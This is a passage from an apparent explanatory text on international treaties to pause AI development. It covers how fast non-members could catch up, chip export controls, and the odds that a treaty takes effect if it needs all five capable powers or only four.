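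When the outsider is a competitor, members may fear that it will overtake them while they hold back. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They thought a pause by both countries without wider enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. Their draft therefore combines limits on members with controls on chip exports to everyone outside.

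Members could protect themselves by agreeing that the treaty takes effect only once every capable power has joined, but this gives each power a veto. If each of the five is 90% likely to join, independently of the others, there is a 59% chance that all five join and a 92% chance that at least four do. The treaty is therefore much more likely to take effect if it needs only four members. Those four could agree in advance to review their limits if inspectors or intelligence services find that the fifth is close to catching up.
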